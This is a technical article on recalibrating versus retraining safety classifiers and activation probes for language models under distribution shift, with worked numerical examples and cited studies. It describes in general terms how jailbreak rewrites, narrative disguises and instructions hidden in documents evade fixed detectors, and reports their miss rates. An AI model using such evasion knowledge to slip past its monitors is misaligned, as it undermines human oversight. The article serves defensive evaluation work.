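# When recalibrating a fixed safety classifier is enough under distribution shift

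## Harm detectors, thresholds and the three kinds of shift

A harm detector is a program that screens a language model's prompts and responses for content that a policy forbids, such as help with a cyberattack or encouragement to self-harm. It gives each prompt or response a score, which is higher the more likely the text is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores at or above it. The system may then block the flagged text, send it to a human reviewer or just log it.

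Developers usually train the detector once, choose the threshold on labelled examples and then leave both alone. Meanwhile, new users arrive with new purposes, attackers find new wordings, the company rewrites its policy, or a new release replaces the language model. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers validated a system (the source) and the data it now receives (the target).

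An operator can respond to shift by recalibrating the detector or retraining it. Recalibration changes the threshold, or how the operator converts scores into probabilities, and leaves the detector's learned weights as they are. Retraining changes the weights or the reference examples, which is more expensive because it takes fresh labels, computing time and another round of testing. Recalibration is enough in some cases and useless in others, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

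### What a detector computes

Some detectors are separate classifiers that take the text itself as input. One example is OpenAI's free moderation service, which returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories of harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). Other detectors are activation probes, which are small classifiers that take the language model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that the model computes anyway as it processes a text, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini. Its findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

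A frozen detector's learned weights stay fixed, so it gives the same text the same score even when the traffic changes. Probes are a partial exception because they read a language model's hidden states. When the developer replaces the model, the same prompt produces different hidden states, and its score changes even though the probe has not. Shire and Kim (2026) study this situation in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They consider a probe whose threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts before a model update that the probe's owner did not schedule.

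A detector's scores are often not probabilities, even when they fall between 0 and 1. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of inputs scored 0.8 are harmful. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against assuming that off-the-shelf tools such as Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, are calibrated. OpenAI, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, describes its own model's scores as calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. Even a justified claim of calibration holds only for particular data, because a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples that differ in their share of positive cases (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*).

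### Error rates, precision and the harmful share

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Together they form the operating point, and lowering the threshold raises both. Some papers report the miss rate, which is one minus the TPR, instead of the TPR.

Each rate is computed within one class, so it depends on which inputs of that class appear but not on how common harm is. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary benign prompts and 6.7% of benign questions about computer security, which resemble attacks. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benign inputs it was measured on.

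AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. It measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose a model update raises every score by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't either, but some benign inputs now cross the threshold. Shire and Kim say that a detector "fails closed" when the share of benign prompts it flags at least doubles, and "fails open" when that share falls to half or less. AUROC can remain high in either case.

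The harmful share, also called the prevalence or the prior, is the fraction of all inputs that are harmful. It tends to be far higher in test sets than in real traffic. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a Polish-language detector on texts deliberately chosen so that 45% were harmful or potentially harmful. Gadzi Język, one benchmark for the same detector, consists of toxic prompts, 97% of which concern crime. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) calculated that a classifier that flags every input as crime, and as nothing else, would score 0.910 on this benchmark on micro F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

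Unsafe content is a small share of ordinary traffic. The real-world Taiwanese data used for *TWGuard* (2026), a safety guardrail adapted to Taiwan, were 7.2% unsafe. Wu and Resnick estimated that the toxic share of comments on news topics in 2022 ranged from 7.75% on Reddit to 12.93% on YouTube. For some harms the share is much lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare", so rare that small differences in measurement noticeably change the reported figures.

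The harmful share matters because of precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. Writing π for the harmful share,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02 on validation data that are 10% harmful. The harmful share then drops to 0.5%, but the distributions of harmful inputs and of benign inputs stay the same. The counts per 100,000 inputs are as follows.

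| Per 100,000 inputs | Harmful share 10% | Harmful share 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 10,000 | 500 |
| Harmful inputs flagged | 9,000 | 450 |
| Benign inputs | 90,000 | 99,500 |
| Benign inputs flagged | 1,800 | 1,990 |
| All flags | 10,800 | 2,440 |
| Precision | 83% | 18% |

When harmful inputs become much rarer, a reviewer could easily conclude that an unchanged detector has broken. The detector still catches nine in ten harmful inputs and wrongly flags two in a hundred benign ones, so the number of false alarms barely rises. But because there is less harm to catch, the share of flags that are correct falls from five in six to fewer than one in five.

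When few prompts are harmful, small differences in FPR have large effects on precision. Wróbel and colleagues tested two Polish detectors of the same size on real user prompts. Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.65% and an FPR of 0.63%, while HerBERT-PL-Guard had a precision of 31.55% and an FPR of 4.70%. These figures imply that each detector caught about 2.2 harmful prompts for every hundred benign prompts it screened, so nearly the whole gap in precision comes from false alarms.

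### Three kinds of shift

In the running example only the harmful share moved. Other things can move, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let x be an input and y its label, harmful or benign. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular input with a particular label, and it factorises in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x).

In the factorization p(y) p(x|y), p(y) is the share of inputs that are harmful, and p(x|y) describes what harmful and benign inputs each look like. In the factorization p(x) p(y|x), p(x) is the overall mix of inputs, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given input counts as harmful. The kinds of shift differ in which of these terms stay the same.

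Prior shift, also called label shift, changes p(y) but not p(x|y). It arises almost automatically when developers add randomly chosen harmful prompts to a validation set, raising their share from, say, 0.5% to 10%, and then deploy the detector on ordinary traffic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that if the inputs within each class keep their distribution, a frozen detector's outputs within each class do too, because the output depends on the label only through the input. The detector's TPR and FPR therefore stay the same under prior shift.

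Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x). For example, after a company connects its chatbot to a programming tool, the detector starts to receive long source code files instead of short questions. Any given text would still get the same label under the policy, but most of the detector's inputs are now of a kind that was rare in the validation data.

In concept shift, the boundary of the class moves, which changes p(y|x). Suppose a platform that used to permit instructions for picking locks decides to forbid them. The same people may go on sending the same messages, so p(x) stays the same, but some of those messages now have a different label. González and colleagues consider this the hardest case for any learned system because the change happens outside the data the system has seen. They expect any remedy to involve further learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

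The definitions of the three shifts can overlap. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone planning self-harm. If the label depends on the asker's intent, the text is harmful only with some probability, and that probability falls when fewer people with harmful intent use the service. So p(y|x) can change under prior shift even when the policy stays the same. Where the text alone determines the label, a drop in the harmful share changes p(x) but not p(y|x), so it also meets the definition of covariate shift. González and colleagues remove this overlap by requiring that p(x|y) also change under covariate shift. Under that convention, prior shift changes the proportions of the two classes but not the distribution of texts within each class.

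A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards. A new jailbreak wording brings covariate shift, though it is easily mistaken for a new kind of harm and so for concept shift. When attackers start to wrap a forbidden request in a short story, the mix of inputs changes, but the policy already forbade that request. González and colleagues accordingly associate adversarial inputs with covariate shift.

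A detector can miss far more attacks at the same threshold even when the definition of an attack hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite plain attack prompts as narratives, and used an automated check to confirm that the responses were still harmful. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of the plain attacks and 42.5% of the rewritten ones at the same threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) fixed the thresholds of three released detectors at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary benign prompts, then changed the attacks. The larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 missed 1% of familiar jailbreak prompts and 69% of instructions hidden in documents to hijack the model's task. It had already missed 53% of the attacks in the source data, so shift does not account for all of that 69%.

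Even if every text keeps its label, the proportion of harmful texts at a given score can change, because the detector reduces each text to a single number. Wu and Resnick explain this with two inputs that receive the same score, one harmful and one benign. If the harmful one becomes more common, a larger share of the inputs at that score is harmful, although neither label has changed. A threshold uses only the score, so it treats both inputs the same way.

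Replacing the language model is also hard to classify under this scheme, because the kind of shift depends on what x stands for. Nothing has shifted if x is the prompt, but everything may have if x is the set of hidden states that a probe takes as input. The closest case in González and colleagues' classification is a damaged sensor or a camera under new lighting, which they treat as covariate shift. The comparison is imperfect because the same hidden states may now come from a different sort of prompt, in which case p(y|x) has changed too.

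### What "restoring performance" can mean

Whether the detector in the running example needs any repair depends on what its operator wanted from it.

Many operators want to hold a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two of Anthropic's jailbreak defences so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. (This rate includes refusals of harmful inputs, but those inputs are so rare that it is close to the FPR.) On production traffic, the same two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, which shows that a threshold set to meet a budget exactly on one population may not do so on another.

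The opposite priority, keeping a required TPR, suits a detector whose flags lead to a closer look instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also built a two-stage system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that about 10% of all traffic would go on to the second stage.

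An operator may instead want to minimise expected cost, which means putting a price on each kind of error:

expected cost per input = π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions 2. Because these weights multiply rates rather than counts, they already account for how rare attacks are. If attacks became much more common, the weights would be out of date.

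Finally, the operator may need correct probabilities, for instance to rank a review queue by risk or to combine the score with other evidence about an account.

In the running example, the harmful share falls from 10% to 0.5%, while the FPR stays at 2% and the TPR at 90%. An operator who caps the FPR at 2% or requires a TPR of 90% doesn't need to change anything, even though most flagged inputs are now false alarms. An operator who minimises a weighted total of misses and false alarms does need to change the threshold. Suppose a miss counts as much as twenty false alarms. Per 100,000 inputs, misses used to count as much as 20,000 false alarms, compared with 1,800 actual false alarms. Now they count as much as 1,000, compared with 1,990 actual ones, and the threshold that minimises the total is higher than it was. An operator who uses the scores as probabilities also needs to correct them,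 because scores that were right at a 10% harmful share overstate the probability of harm at 0.5%.

Three adjustments are possible without retraining, and the simplest is a new threshold. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that custom policies based on its moderation scores "may need recalibration over time", because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. Wróbel and colleagues say the second version of Bielik Guard came from correcting the threshold for crime. The smaller model's precision on user prompts rose from 67% to 78%, while its TPR on the crime-heavy Gadzi Język dataset fell from 70% to 56%. Its AUROC on that dataset also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959. A new threshold alone cannot lower AUROC, so the two versions probably differ in some other way too.

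A new prior adjusts the detector's probabilities to the current share of harmful inputs, using a short formula and no retraining. A new score-to-probability map refits the whole relation between score and observed frequency on labelled data, typically as a smooth S-shaped curve. It can correct scores that are systematically overconfident or underconfident, whatever the cause. None of the three adjustments changes how the detector ranks inputs, as long as the new map never reverses the order of two scores, so that ranking limits what any of them can restore.

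## What a new threshold can and cannot restore

A detector ranks all inputs from the highest score to the lowest and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds inputs to the flagged set and removes none, so the TPR and the FPR rise together.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. Changing the threshold only moves the detector to another point on the same curve. To catch more harmful inputs at the same FPR, the detector would have to rank the inputs differently.

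Converting the scores with an increasing function doesn't help, because a threshold on the original scores could flag the same inputs. Suppose the operator replaces each score s with g(s), where g is an increasing function, and flags an input when g(s) is at least τ. If an input with a score of 0.6 is flagged, every input with a higher score is flagged too, because g gives it a higher value. The flagged inputs are therefore those above some threshold on the original scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove this for any map that never reverses the order of two scores. Such a map leaves the ROC curve unchanged unless it has flat stretches, which give some different scores the same value and so remove the thresholds between them.

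Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, show that the slope of the curve at a given score equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among harmful inputs than among benign ones. Where the ratio is 12, lowering the threshold slightly adds about twelve points of TPR for each point of FPR. This ratio usually falls as the threshold drops. Where it rises instead, the curve dips below a straight line between two of its points, and the operator can reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the two thresholds. This is the only way to do better than the curve with the same scores in the same order, and it helps only where the curve dips.

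### A worked example

Suppose benign inputs have scores drawn from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful inputs have scores drawn from N(3,1). A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs and 75% of harmful ones. When both standard deviations are 1, AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), where the gap is the distance between the means and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A gap of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98.

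If a model update adds 0.5 to every score, the old threshold flags 3.4% of benign inputs and 88% of harmful ones, so reviewers see more than three times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold by 0.5, to 2.83, restores both original rates exactly.

Suppose instead that harmful scores fall to N(1.5,1) while benign scores do not change. The FPR is still 1%, so checking benign traffic would not reveal the problem, but the TPR has dropped to 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.83 restores the TPR to 75% but raises the FPR to about 20%. With 500 harmful inputs in every 100,000, the operator would again catch 375, but with about 20,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

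Finally, suppose attackers find a disguise that makes half of all harmful inputs score like benign ones. The detector catches 75% of the undisguised half and 1% of the disguised half, or 38% overall. To get back to 75%, it would have to flag nearly all the undisguised inputs and half of the disguised ones. It would then also flag half of all benign inputs, since they score like the disguised ones.

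| Change | FPR at 2.33 | TPR at 2.33 | AUROC | TPR after resetting the FPR to 1% | FPR needed for a TPR of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| Harmful scores fall to N(1.5,1) | 1% | 20% | 0.86 | 20% | 20% |
| Half of harmful inputs score like benign ones | 1% | 38% | 0.74 | 38% | 50% |

AUROC separates the repairable case from the other two here because the damage is large. If only 5% of harmful inputs were disguised, AUROC would still be 0.96, even though the detector would miss 99% of the disguised ones.

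### Translation and attenuation

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, ran a similar comparison on artificial data and also retrained the probe to see how much of the loss could be recovered at all. The motivation was quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Developers often fit a probe on the full-precision model and then deploy it on the quantized one. Some quantization methods add a constant offset to parts of the hidden states, which can shift all the probe's scores by the same amount.

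The original probe classified 73.5% of examples correctly. After a large translation, its AUROC stayed at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell to 55.0%, not much better than chance. Refitting the threshold raised accuracy to 71.9%, recovering 91% of the loss. Refitting on the scores from before the translation also gave 71.9%, so the remaining 9% probably came from estimating the threshold on a limited sample, not from the translation.

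Varshney then weakened the signal by shrinking the hidden states along one direction that carried about 78% of the variance in the probe's scores. The other directions were not shrunk, so their noise made up a larger share of the scores and the ranking got worse.

| Damage | AUROC | Accuracy at old threshold | Accuracy at refitted threshold | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large translation | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% | 91% |
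| Signal shrunk to 0.6 of its size | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% | 17% |
| Signal shrunk to 0.3 of its size | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% | 37% |

The loss in the last column is the gap between the damaged probe and a probe retrained on the damaged data. Retraining restored accuracy to its original level in the milder case of shrinkage, and nearly to that level in the severe case. The hidden states still held the information, so new weights could compensate for the shrunken direction. A new threshold cannot do this, because it acts only after the probe has added the directions together.

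These perturbations are artificial, so they show what each repair can do but not how often either kind of damage occurs. Translation-like damage does happen in practice. Shire and Kim found real model updates that moved a probe's FPR far from its target while AUROC barely changed.

An operator who has kept some old prompts can check without labels whether the order of the scores has changed, by scoring the prompts through both models and plotting the new scores against the old. Varshney recommends fitting a line to this plot. Translation gave a slope of exactly 1, and the two cases of shrinkage gave slopes of 0.69 and 0.45. The scatter around the line probably matters more than its slope, since shrinking every score by the same factor would lower the slope without changing the order. But scatter doesn't prove that the classifier got worse, because when Varshney amplified the signal, the order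 changed and AUROC rose to 0.825.

People who test detectors on new data easily confuse the two failures. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of safety detectors for models that handle images and text, calls this "the most common error in this literature".

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

Operators who use classifier scores as probabilities face the same limit. The Brier score, a common measure of how good such probabilities are, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with harmful counted as 1 and benign as 0. Lower is better. It is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability.

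Let S be the detector's score, Y the outcome, and C the actual share of harmful inputs among those with score S. The expected Brier score splits into two parts:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The calibration loss, E[(S − C)²], measures how far the scores lie from the observed frequencies. The refinement loss, E[C(1 − C)], measures how mixed harmful and benign inputs are at each score. It is zero only if every score is given only to harmful inputs or only to benign ones. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey, credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scores in general split this way.

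Suppose a detector gives only two scores. Out of 1,000 inputs, 100 score 0.9, and 60 of those are harmful. The other 900 score 0.2, and 18 of those are harmful. The Brier score is 0.080, made up of 0.038 calibration loss and 0.042 refinement loss. Recalibration replaces 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.2 with 0.02, which removes the calibration loss and nearly halves the Brier score. But the refinement loss remains, and the operator still can't tell which 60 of the 100 high-scoring inputs are harmful.

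Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that no function of the score can reduce the loss below the refinement loss, not even one that reverses the order of some scores. They divide the refinement loss into two parts. One is uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew everything about the input. The other, the grouping loss, comes from information the detector discarded when it reduced the input to one number. In their example, half of all inputs have a 90% chance of being positive and half have a 10% chance, and the classifier scores everything 0.5. This classifier is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the two groups. Its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss. If the text alone determines whether an input is harmful, all of the refinement loss is grouping loss, which a better detector could in principle remove.

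Refinement loss also measures the loss that remains after choosing the best threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) considers an operator who faces every relative weighting of misses and false alarms equally often and picks the best threshold for each. The operator's expected loss then equals the refinement loss computed on the convex hull of the ROC curve.

Recalibration can make a classifier's probabilities much more accurate without improving its decisions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag content from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident. Hu corrected each with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the model's answer by a constant. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant was 9.0, which turns a stated confidence of 99.9% into 68%. The correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of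 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. It changed none of the decisions, because an answer with a probability above 50% stays above 50% after the division, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of benign content.

### The name of the shift does not settle the matter

The kind of shift does not always determine the repair. Prior shift comes closest to doing so, because it always leaves the ROC curve unchanged. In *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, Tasche (2025) uses this as a test. If AUROC has changed, the shift cannot be a pure prior shift. An unchanged AUROC does not show that the shift is a prior shift, because adding 0.5 to every score also leaves AUROC unchanged.

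Covariate shift and concept shift are less predictable. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, defines a broad class of shifts in which the probability of harm may change for every input, but a text that was more likely to be harmful than another before the shift must remain so afterwards. This class includes prior shift, covariate shift and some concept shifts. Scott considers an operator who can flag only a fixed share of traffic and wants to catch as much harm as possible. For shifts in this class, the best rule after the shift keeps the source ranking and changes only the threshold, which the operator can set using unlabelled traffic.

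A frozen detector may still need retraining under covariate shift. Scott's result is about ranking inputs by their true probability of harm, and it assumes that the source data cover every kind of input found in the target. A real detector only approximates that probability, and probably does so worst on inputs unlike its training data. When attackers wrap forbidden requests in short stories, the true order of the inputs stays the same, but the detector may score the disguised requests like fiction. Tasche adds that even requiring the true order to stay the same is a strong condition, and suspects that it holds less often than one would hope.

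A new threshold can handle some concept shifts but not others. Suppose a platform forbids detailed instructions for making weapons and then extends the ban to vague ones. If the classifier already scored vague instructions just below detailed ones, lowering the threshold is enough to enforce the new policy. A new ban on lock-picking instructions is harder to enforce if the classifier scores them like questions about home repair, because any threshold low enough to catch them will flag those questions too.

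Prior shift and covariate shift have nearly opposite effects, as Van Amsterdam (2024) shows for medical prediction models in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Prior shift makes only a model's probabilities wrong. Under covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones may improve or worsen. This guarantee requires the score to be right for each individual input, not just on average at each score. For example, suppose a detector scores every input 0.5, when half of the inputs are 90% likely to be harmful and the other half are 10% likely. Its scores are right on average, but if the first group grows to four-fifths of the traffic, 74% of the inputs scored 0.5 are harmful.

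The table assumes that the operator has left the threshold alone.

| Shift | ROC curve | FPR | TPR | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises and falls with the harmful share | Lost |
| Covariate shift | Can improve or worsen | Can move | Can move | Can move | Kept only if the score was right for each input |
| Concept shift: stricter policy, same order | Can move, but the old order is still the best | Falls | Falls | Rises | Lost: scores too low |
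| Concept shift: newly banned topic with low scores | Worsens | Barely moves | Falls | Barely moves | Lost: low scores too low |
| New language model raises every score equally | Unchanged | Rises | Rises | Usually falls | Lost: scores too high |

Prior shift is the only type of distribution shift that, by definition, leaves the classifier's ranking intact. Under any other type, the operator has to check whether the harmful inputs now arriving still score above the benign ones. If they do, a new threshold is enough.

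### Separate thresholds for known groups

The argument so far applies to a single threshold for all traffic. An operator who knows which language or product each input comes from can set a separate threshold for each language or product. This can give a higher true positive rate than the pooled ROC curve allows at the same overall false positive rate.

Suppose half of the traffic is in English, with scores as in the worked example, and half is in another language in which every score is 1.5 higher. A single threshold must be about 3.56 to hold the overall FPR at 1%. It catches 29% of harmful inputs in English and 83% in the other language, or 56% overall. Separate thresholds of 2.33 for English and 3.83 for the other language also give an overall FPR of 1%, but catch 75% of harmful inputs in both. The classifier's weights and the ranking within each language stay the same. However, an English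 input that scores 2.5 is now flagged while one in the other language that scores 3.5 is not, because the decision uses the language as well as the score.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a score separates positives from negatives perfectly within every group, but places everything in one group above everything in the next. With two groups of equal size the pooled AUROC is 0.75, and with five it is 0.60, although a separate threshold for each group would make no errors. A fall in pooled AUROC may therefore reflect only a change in the mix of groups, so an operator should compute AUROC within each group before retraining.

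Group thresholds can create a new problem if the operator sets them carelessly. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that rescaling the scores so that every group has the same distribution can discard useful information about risk, because if one product really does attract more harmful requests, its scores should be higher.

The method also depends on a group label that the operator can read when the input arrives. The disguised attacks in the worked example are a group too, but nothing marks an input as one of them, so the operator cannot give them their own threshold.

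## Correcting for a known change in the share of harmful traffic

Prior shift doesn't change a detector's ranking, but it makes its probabilities wrong. An operator who knows the new share of harmful traffic can correct the probabilities with arithmetic alone. The correction is easiest to follow when the share is known, but in practice the operator usually has to estimate it first, often without labels.

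### The correction formula

The derivation is shortest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9. In this form Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds of harm, given the input = odds of harm before seeing the input × p(x|harmful)/p(x|benign).

The last factor is the input's likelihood ratio. Prior shift leaves p(x|y) alone, so this ratio stays the same and only the prior odds change. Write π for the old harmful share, π′ for the new one, s for the detector's score and s′ for the corrected score. Dividing the new equation by the old one cancels the likelihood ratio:

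s′/(1 − s′) = k × s/(1 − s), where k = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

In the running example the harmful share falls from 10% to 0.5%. The prior odds fall from 0.111 to 0.00503, so k is 0.045.

| Old score | Old odds | Odds after multiplying by 0.045 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.957 | 22 | 1 | 0.50 |
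| 0.99 | 99 | 4.5 | 0.82 |

An input that used to be as likely harmful as not now has about a 4% chance of being harmful. An input needs an old score of 0.957 to reach a corrected probability of 0.5. The top row is a check on the correction. An input equally common in both classes provides no evidence about whether it is harmful, so its score should equal the harmful share both before and after the change.

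Elkan published a version of this formula in 2001, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derived it again in 2002 and added a procedure for estimating the new share from unlabelled data.

### The cheapest threshold

The corrected probability also determines which inputs an operator should flag to keep costs down. Take an input with probability p of being harmful. Letting it through costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

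p/(1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the operator should flag anything with odds of harm above 1/50, which is a probability of about 0.02. This cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, provided that p is the probability of harm in current traffic.

While 10% of inputs are harmful, the detector's score is the probability that an input is harmful, and the threshold is 0.02. After the share falls to 0.5%, a corrected probability of 0.02 corresponds to old odds of 0.02/0.045 = 0.44, or an old score of about 0.31. The operator can either correct every score and keep the threshold at 0.02, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 0.31, with the same results. Doing both applies the correction twice and raises the effective threshold to an old score of 0.91.

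The normal distributions from the previous section, N(0,1) for benign inputs and N(3,1) for harmful ones, illustrate the size of the effect. Once we convert the raw scores to probabilities, the two thresholds give these results at the new harmful share.

| Per 100,000 inputs, 0.5% harmful | Threshold left at 0.02 | Threshold raised to 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 17.7% | 2.5% |
| TPR | 98% | 85% |
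| False alarms | 17,600 | 2,500 |
| Missed harmful inputs | 10 | 75 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 18,100 | 6,200 |

Raising the threshold cuts the total cost by about two-thirds, but it also lets through 65 more harmful inputs. The operator avoids about 230 false alarms for each extra miss. If that seems like a bad trade, the ratio of 50 was too low, and it is better to revise the ratio than to ignore the formula. Some operators won't want to trade misses against false alarms at all, and a minimum TPR describes their aim better.

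The harmful share can also change which detector has the lowest weighted error. Hu compared the six general-purpose models on this measure, using the false-alarm and miss rates of their yes-or-no answers. When a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the best model at a harmful share of 1% was OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful content but raises few false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B was best from 5% to 25%, and Gemma-2-9B was best at 50%.

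But at a harmful share of 1%, flagging nothing would have done better than any of these models. Under Hu's formula, OLMo-2-7B's expected cost per input is 0.151, measured in false alarms, compared with 0.100 for flagging nothing. A detector improves on flagging nothing only if TPR/FPR exceeds (1 − π)/π divided by the cost ratio, which is 9.9 here, and OLMo-2-7B's ratio is 4.7. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower, since some of Hu's benign items are prompts that developers designed to look harmful. Still, when harm is rare, a detector that does reasonably well on balanced test data can be worse than flagging nothing, unless its operator raises the threshold.

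### When the operator should leave the threshold alone

Many operators set the threshold to keep the false-positive rate within a fixed limit, rather than to minimise expected loss. Under pure prior shift, they don't need to change that threshold, because the false-positive and true-positive rates stay the same however much the harmful share changes.

Applying the correction anyway can make the detector miss more harmful inputs. Suppose the operator in the normal example flags inputs that score at least 0.5, which gives an FPR of 1.3% and a TPR of 78%. The harmful share then falls to 0.5%, and an engineer adds the prior correction to the scoring code but leaves the cutoff at 0.5. The system now flags only inputs with an old score of at least 0.957. The FPR drops to 0.05%, far below what the operator was willing to accept, and the TPR drops to 40%. The corrected probabilities are right, but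 the detector misses nearly three times as many harmful inputs as it would without the correction.

The number of flags and their precision still change at a fixed threshold. In the running example, flags fall from 10,800 to 2,440 per 100,000 inputs, and reviewers would still receive 2,000 if there were no harmful traffic. A wave of attacks can produce more flags than a review team can handle while the FPR stays at its target, so an operator with a fixed number of reviewers also has to monitor the number of flags.

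Precision follows the same rule as the scores. Its odds are

precision/(1 − precision) = (TPR/FPR) × π/(1 − π),

so a change in the harmful share multiplies them by the same k. A precision of 83% means odds of 5. Multiplying by 0.045 gives 0.226, a precision of 18%, which matches the count of flags in the running example. The operator can therefore predict precision at any harmful share from one set of validation results. To keep precision at 83% without losing any TPR, the FPR would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%, and most detectors can't do that by moving a threshold.

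### Precision in a test set and in live traffic

Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use, especially for very rare harms. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images that may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document describing how the model was built and how well it works, separates offline from online evaluation and has a section on interpreting online precision. ROOST, which makes a free review tool and was OpenAI's partner for the launch, reports in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI explains in the card why precision on a held-out evaluation set can differ greatly from precision on real-world traffic.

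If a classifier has a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the images are abusive, its TPR is 19 times its FPR. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, the odds formula gives the same classifier a precision of about 0.2%. The real figure could be higher, because test sets often contain difficult benign images that are rare among ordinary uploads. In that case, the benign class has changed too, and the formula no longer applies exactly.

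Comparing two classifiers on the same traffic avoids the problem, because the harmful share is the same for both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Finding the same number with 52% as many flags would make precision about 1.9 times as high, whatever the harmful share is. The estimate doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

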